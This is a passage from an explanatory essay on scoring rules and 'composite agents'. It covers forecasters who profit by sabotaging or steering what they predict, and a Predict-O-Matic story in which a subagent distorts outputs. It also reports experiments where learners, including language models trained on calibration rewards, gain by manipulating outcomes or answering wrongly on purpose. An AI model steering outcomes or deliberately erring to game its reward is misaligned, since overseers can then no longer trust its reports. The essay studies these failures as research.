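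Shi and colleagues work out which proper scoring rules are principal-aligned. They prove that, in the worst case, a principal with n forecasters has to pay on the order of n times as much under these rules as it would without this protection. They obtain a similar result when the principal's wishes are uncertain or the forecasters' possible actions are limited.

A market saves money by paying forecasters only for changes to the previous forecast. A forecaster who lowers the chance that a launch will succeed from 80% to 50% then receives 0.75 − 0.96 = −0.21 if it succeeds and −0.25 + 0.64 = 0.39 if it fails, which gives him a reason to sabotage it. Paying every forecaster a full score removes that reason, but ten forecasters then cost up to ten times as much as one.

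A composite agent with a fixed total of internal currency can't make these extra payments. If A's and B's winnings sum to zero and A does better when the agent succeeds, B must do better when the agent fails. Every bet on the agent's success therefore gives some subagent a reason to make the agent fail.

Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, apply the same approach to a worker who predicts how long a task will take and also controls how hard he works. Under a rule that subtracts the square of the error, a worker who predicted six days and could finish in four would do best to waste two. Their remedy makes the score fall with every extra day, while keeping the honest forecast optimal. For a task of at most ten days, one such rule is

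score = 100 − 20t + 2tr − r²

where t is the time taken and r the prediction. With a prediction of six, the worker scores 32 for finishing in four days and only 16 for finishing in six. If he expected four days all along, he would have done better still by predicting four, which scores 36. Bacon and colleagues also prevent the worker and his manager from profiting together by agreeing on a slow but predictable schedule. Their result requires that the worker would not otherwise prefer to slack. A subagent that wants the task to fail for its own reasons is outside the model.

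### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

A forecaster who can't act may still influence the result if others act on the forecast, as in Hudson's intensive care unit. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward such influence, and proposes rules that remove the incentive in a model where the user can audit predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that if there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has a bounded influence on them, a scoring rule can bring the forecaster's best report as close as desired to one that is correct once people have reacted to it, but that no rule can do this with more than two outcomes.

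The forecaster may also prefer one decision to another. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain seems likely. The weather forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the forecast of rain is 50% or more, the forecaster earns 1 minus the squared error of his forecast, and the kickback is worth 0.20 to him. He believes the chance of rain is 30%. An honest report has an expected score of 0.79. If he reports 50%, his expected score falls to 0.75, but the kickback raises his total to 0.95, so he lies. Boutilier's solution is to choose the payment so that it forms a proper scoring rule when added to the forecaster's private benefit. The mayor can do this by deducting 0.20 whenever she rents the hall. Reporting 50% then has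 an expected total of 0.75, which is less than the 0.79 he expects from an honest report.

To set the deduction, the mayor has to know what each decision is worth to the forecaster. If the kickback is worth 0.21 and the mayor deducts only 0.20, the forecaster still has 0.01 to gain from a lie, and he will lie whenever he believes the chance of rain is between 40% and 50%. Boutilier derives general bounds on this kind of error and on the decision-maker's resulting loss. The loss is often modest, because the forecaster is most tempted to lie when the mayor is almost indifferent between park and hall.

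Wüthrich and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who doesn't know a forecaster's private stake can't completely remove manipulation if the budget is limited and the decision depends on the forecasts. In their example, a city decides how much to spend on flood barriers after consulting experts, some of whom own land or have ties to builders. The lower bound on the worst-case distortion is proportional to the experts' total stake divided by the city's budget for paying them. It also grows with the square of how steeply spending responds to the forecasts. Bribes are easier to stop, because a large enough budget can make them cost more than the briber would gain.

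These results are discouraging for a composite agent that takes whichever option looks best, because a tiny change in a forecast can flip its choice. Each subagent also has its own aims, which give it a stake in almost every decision. If the designer knew those aims, Boutilier's method would charge a subagent for each decision it likes, much as the action auction does.

### Forecasting a substitute signal

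The mayor will see whether it rains no matter where she holds the ceremony, so she can always score the forecast. But a company that chooses between two products never learns how the rejected one would have sold. Wang and Pfeiffer therefore pay forecasters for predicting a "proxy", which is something the company can observe whichever product it chooses.

In their main design, the decision-maker has a private signal about one of the products, such as a test result. In their simulations, the signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the product would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. The forecasters have similar signals. They take turns predicting her signal, and she pays each one for improving on the previous prediction. She then combines the final prediction with her own signal and always picks the product that looks better.

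For example, suppose a product starts with an even chance of success and two forecasters each receive a favourable signal. Together these signals raise its chance of success to 80%. The honest prediction for the decision-maker's signal is then 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60%. The decision-maker can recover the 80% from this prediction, because a prediction of q implies a chance of success of 3q − 1.

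A signal that arrives even if the company never launches the product can deter the blocking bet without exploration. Suppose A wants the company to reject the product and predicts a favourable signal with probability 1/3, as if the product were sure to fail. If the signal concerns that product, A's expected score under the logarithmic rule is about 0.15 lower than if it reported honestly. A may still accept the loss if it cares enough about the decision.

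A decision-maker with no signal of her own can give one adviser a share of the profits in return for his signal, and ask the other advisers to predict that signal. Or she can question two people and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty based on earlier tasks to stop them from agreeing blindly. In a simulation of the main design, the forecasters learned to perform about as well as a Bayesian reasoner with access to all their signals.

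The design assumes that the signals are independent once the product's true prospects are fixed, and that the people who supply the proxy don't collude with those who predict it. It also rewards only knowledge that the proxy reflects. If B knows that a test overlooks a dangerous fault, B earns most by predicting that the product will pass the test. Somebody might also control the proxy itself. If A can tamper with the test, A can again bet on an outcome it controls. In a July 2026 advisory, summarised by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, CFTC staff raise the same concern about the data that exchanges use to settle bets, and they want to assess the risk of manipulation separately for each source.

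### Separation inside a composite agent

A regulator can keep bettors from controlling what they bet on because bettors can spend their winnings elsewhere. Internal currency, however, buys only influence over the composite agent. If winning bets never led to control, subagents that want control would have no reason to forecast well. Fully separating betting from control would therefore end steering by removing these subagents' reason to bet.

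A designer could instead build forecasters that care only about their scores, and leave the actions to other subagents that never bet. The forecasters could still influence choices through their reports, so the agent would need proxies, random choice or some other protection against blocking bets. The designer would also need another way to divide control among the subagents that act. With fixed weights, Alice and Bob would lose the bargain that raised each one's expected value from 20 to 27.

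The designer could also separate betting from control only partly, by banning a subagent from betting on what happens while it is in charge, as some exchanges ban people who can influence an event. Suppose the heaviest subagent chooses the actions, A has a weight of 0.55, and B and C bet against each other on the results. A can no longer gain weight by choosing actions that make its own bets win. But because A never bets, it can't lose weight either, so it stays at 0.55 and remains in charge forever, however little it knows.

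Choosing a new controller at random each round, with probabilities equal to the weights, would fix this. A would be in charge in 55% of rounds and could bet in the other 45%, so its weight would depend only on forecasts it made while another subagent chose the actions, which comes close to measuring predictive merit directly. But measuring a dominant subagent this way is slow, because one with 99% of the weight would bet in only one round out of a hundred.

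The ban also depends on knowing which subagents control which outcomes. A could stack the deck during its own turn and bet on the card during B's. It could also tell C the colour, let C place the bet, and collect a favour from C later. Popular Information observes that Van Dyke could have made himself much harder to catch by passing his information to someone else. To enforce the ban, a composite agent would need a part that looks for such arrangements, and the designer would have to keep that part from betting too.

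## What divides these views

Designers who think that learning systems rarely discover steering, or that its gains soon disappear, have little reason to randomize choices or stop subagents from betting. Others may not want to prevent steering at all, because they think a subagent deserves some credit for making its own predictions come true.

### Whether keeping one's word is merit

Suppose a composite agent made up of subagents A and B can spend each day mending fences or crossing a river. A does the mending. A puts the chance of finishing by nightfall at 90% and B puts it at 70%, and A does finish on 90% of days. The river is low enough to cross on 80% of days, but A puts the chance at 30% and B at 70%. A is in charge and mends fences every day.

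One can score the two subagents on the actions the agent actually takes, or average their scores over actions that someone else chooses, for instance by tossing a coin. Under the logarithmic rule, the two tests rank them differently:

| Test | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions actually taken (always fences) | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Actions chosen by a coin toss (fences or river) | −0.68 | −0.48 |

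The argument for the first test is that A's forecast is useful. Anyone planning to let the cattle out at dusk should rely on A's 90% rather than B's 70%. Doing what one says one will do is also not trivial. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models from six labs to forecast their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models had only a description of the situation, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but the models' forecasts for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. A composite agent could hardly plan around forecasts like these from its subagents, so it has some reason to reward subagents that do what they say they will.

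The case for the second test is that the weight A earns on fences also gives it more say about the river, where it is badly wrong. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that change the behaviour of the people they describe. In the worst case, the people in the data make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. An app's model could then look accurate on existing users and fail on new ones. Rodemann and colleagues find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* also points out that a correct forecast doesn't have to describe a good outcome.

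Much of this dispute seems to come from using one weight both to track a subagent's reliability and to set its influence. If the agent recorded kept promises separately, other subagents could plan around subagent A without giving it more influence. The action auction comes close to this, since it doesn't reward subagents for being predictable.

The second test has problems too. Its result depends on who chooses the actions. If that person mended fences on more than about 81% of days, A would come out ahead again. The coin also stops A from choosing between fences and river, but A still controls how the mending goes. That control is harmless with fences, but it would let A pass the test with a stacked deck. A fair test has to remove all of A's control, including any that is hidden.

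An experiment could show how much the choice of test matters. The designer would let someone else choose the action on randomly selected days, then compare how the subagents rank for accuracy on those days with how they rank when they are in charge. If subagents that predict well when in charge also predict well on the other days, the choice of test matters little. No experiment can decide whether reliability ought to earn influence, since that depends on what the composite agent is for.

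### Whether unearned gains last

In 2006, Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a formal counterpart to Hanson's claim that ignorant bettors go broke. They showed that if traders live forever, and one of them learns by Bayes' rule and has not ruled out the truth, then every trader who keeps any wealth ends up with correct beliefs.

Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, describe a market in which this fails. Each week, traders bet on a signal that is either 1 or 0. One can think of it as a journalist who writes either an optimistic or a pessimistic article, with a chance of optimism equal to the average optimism of the public. The traders bet as Kelly bettors do, so their wealth follows the same formula as the weights of subagents. Two averages matter:

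true probability of a 1 = simple average of all traders' beliefs

market price = average of all traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth

After each signal, every trader's belief moves a small step towards what happened. A few traders die each week, and newcomers with random beliefs and a standard amount of wealth replace them.

Bouchaud and Farmer first consider a version without deaths or betting, in which people weigh all past signals equally. Nearly all disagreement disappears within 75 rounds, but people settle on a different probability in each run of the simulation. Everyone ends up right, but only because their own opinions made that probability correct.

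When traders bet and die, their disagreement never ends. Bouchaud and Farmer simulated a million traders over 300 years, giving them a life expectancy of 50 years and a memory of about one year. All received the same income, yet the median trader had only 39% of a newcomer's wealth. A trader at the 99th percentile had about nine times a newcomer's wealth, and one at the 99.9th percentile had about fifty times a newcomer's wealth. The price was within 1% of the true probability much of the time, but it was sometimes off by more than 15%.

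The price goes wrong because rich traders influence it more than they influence the signal. The richest are usually those whose bold bets happened to succeed, and better-informed traders correct the price too slowly to displace them. Suppose the true probability is 50% and a share costs 50.5 cents, an error of 1%. A trader who knew the true probability would typically take about 267 years to double its wealth. If the error were 15%, doubling would take little more than a year, but errors that large are uncommon.

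A composite agent differs from this market in one important way, because its subagents' influence over events depends on their wealth. To see what this changes, take a rich trader with 9 units of wealth who gives a 1 a probability of 60%, and a poor trader with 1 unit who gives it 40%. The price is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. What each of them gains or loses on average depends on what drives the signal:

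| What drives the signal | True probability | Rich trader's average return | Poor trader's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of beliefs | 0.50 | −0.7% | +5.9% |
| Halfway between the two averages | 0.54 | −0.3% | +3.0% |
| Average weighted by wealth | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Richest trader's belief alone | 0.60 | +0.2% | −1.5% |

Bouchaud and Farmer's market corresponds to the top row, where the rich trader loses wealth by being wrong. This correction weakens as the signal depends more on wealth. It disappears when the agent draws its actions from the weighted average forecast, and one subagent eventually takes over by luck. When the subagent with the most weight decides alone, the effect reverses and the rich trader gets richer.

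In this respect, the model probably understates how long unearned weight would last in a composite agent, but it may overstate it in another. Bouchaud and Farmer call the replacement of traders essential to their result and the feedback from beliefs to the signal secondary, whereas subagents need not be replaced. No trader steers their market either, since each is one of a million. The model is good evidence that lucky gains can persist, but weaker evidence about deliberate ones.

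Simulations of rich manipulators do not settle this question either. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a rich trader with a biased valuation moves the price in proportion to its share of the market's capital. How long the distortion lasts depends on how fast the other traders learn and how much they follow the crowd.

A subagent can quickly lose unearned weight once it no longer controls the agent's actions. In the own-action bet, five rounds in charge raised A's odds to 297 to 1. If a coin toss then determined the agent's direction, A's odds would typically fall below even within 14 rounds. But a subagent with that much weight will normally stay in charge, so the views mainly differ on whether anything takes control away from it. Bouchaud and Farmer note that a wealth or inheritance tax would reduce inequality and help prices reveal what people believe. A similar tax on weight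 would weaken a steering subagent, but it would also weaken one that had earned its weight.

A simulation could test this by varying how much the signal depends on wealth, removing the richest trader's influence at a random moment, and measuring how long its unearned wealth takes to disappear.

### Whether learners find steering unprompted

Demski described this worry early on, in a 2019 short story, "The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic", about a forecasting system built to be as accurate as possible. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes passages in which the system's forecasts move share prices and votes, and in which a dreadful but predictable future would minimise its errors. In another passage, the narrator is a subagent, a cluster of connections inside the system that thinks strategically and has gained influence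 by predicting well. It sometimes distorts the output for its own purposes, but the learning algorithm keeps it because the rest of its information is so useful.

The real cases in the same post mostly involve people. For example, users of the betting site PredictIt apparently published a fake poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Such cases show that steering can be profitable, but not that a learning system would discover it.

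*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), a reply to the story, considers a predictor that does not think of itself as part of the world. Its model might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic without the predictor recognising that machine as itself. The predictor would then have no reason to choose forecasts for their effects.

The usual way of training a forecaster gives some support to this reply. Gradient descent adjusts a forecast towards an outcome that has already occurred, so it doesn't normally reward the forecast for having changed that outcome. (Hudson's simulated models learned to manipulate because their training did take this effect into account.) *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways in which forecasters could come to influence outcomes anyway:

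- A model may search for the forecast with the best expected score, either because its designers built it to do so or because it learned to.
- Some other pressure, such as economic competition, may select the forecasters that score best.
- A model trained only on historical data may carry its habits into a setting where its forecasts have effects.
- Developers may build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients.

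Betting for weight is itself a selection pressure, because a subagent that happens to steer the actions it bets on will gain weight even if it does not model why its forecasts come true.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how much such pressures matter. In their first experiment, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other became exactly zero in the next round, which made it perfectly predictable. A learner that did this increased its current error to make its future task easier.

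In the second experiment, a learner played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its present reward by 0.5 but lowered its next reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its present reward, so it should have defected every time. If it cooperated, it was improving its future circumstances, which the designers did not want.

Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners in large populations with frequent replacement often changed their own inputs, although the measure of success had stayed the same. Further tests on the prisoner's dilemma separated two causes:

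| Training method | Did learners act to change their future inputs? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, present reward only | Almost never |
| Population-based training | Often, with large populations and frequent replacement |
| A second learning process that rewards total score over several rounds | Yes, but not when it counted only one round |
| Q-learning, present reward only | In 10 of 30 runs, from a specially chosen starting point |

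Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards. The learner usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated the move before. It credited that benefit to the current move. Without the special starting point, every Q-learner learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved click predictions faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The site usually ended up with a single type of user. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak learners can't exploit the opportunity to predict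 better by changing users' interests.

They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that each learner's investment benefited another learner. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in the first two experiments but did not help on the news site. A composite agent could also rotate its subagents between tasks, but only if it had enough similar tasks that did not affect one another.

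These experiments show convincingly that selection can produce steering without any change in the stated goal. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a large system, because Krueger and colleagues made the environments so simple that a learner was very likely to find a way to steer.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these tests on large language models in 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions and state their confidence. Such a model is making an own-action bet, because it controls whether its answer is right. Suppose it states confidence c and receives 1 − 2(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −2c² for a wrong one. If it has a 30% chance of getting a question right, trying to answer correctly and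 stating 30% confidence earns −0.12 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Under this rule, the model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever it has less than an even chance of being right. Replacing both 2s with 1s removes the incentive, because honest effort on the same question then earns 0.09. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses this safer version. Tan and colleagues report that deliberate errors appeared on practical sets of questions under vulnerable rules, while the safer rules resisted them. They add that earlier experiments with vulnerable rules produced no clear evidence of the problem. The positive result involves an incentive that the reward openly gave the model, so it doesn't show that a model will find a hidden one.

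A model trained to predict itself could also improve its score by becoming more predictable. Blandfort and Pawar found that training on a model's own record improved some narrow forecasts but also changed the behaviour being forecast, so the model partly described how it used to behave. In *Looking Inward* (2024), by contrast, a version of GPT-4o whose behaviour had changed predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. The results also held on prompts where behaviour was about equally varied before and after training, which suggests that the models did not succeed just by becoming easier to predict.

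A more direct test would train a population of language models to forecast in a setting where their forecasts affect what happens, and replace the least accurate models with copies of the most accurate. A second population would receive the same training without the replacements. If only the first population made its surroundings easier to predict, and it lost its advantage when someone else chose the actions, then selection for accuracy would have produced unintended steering.
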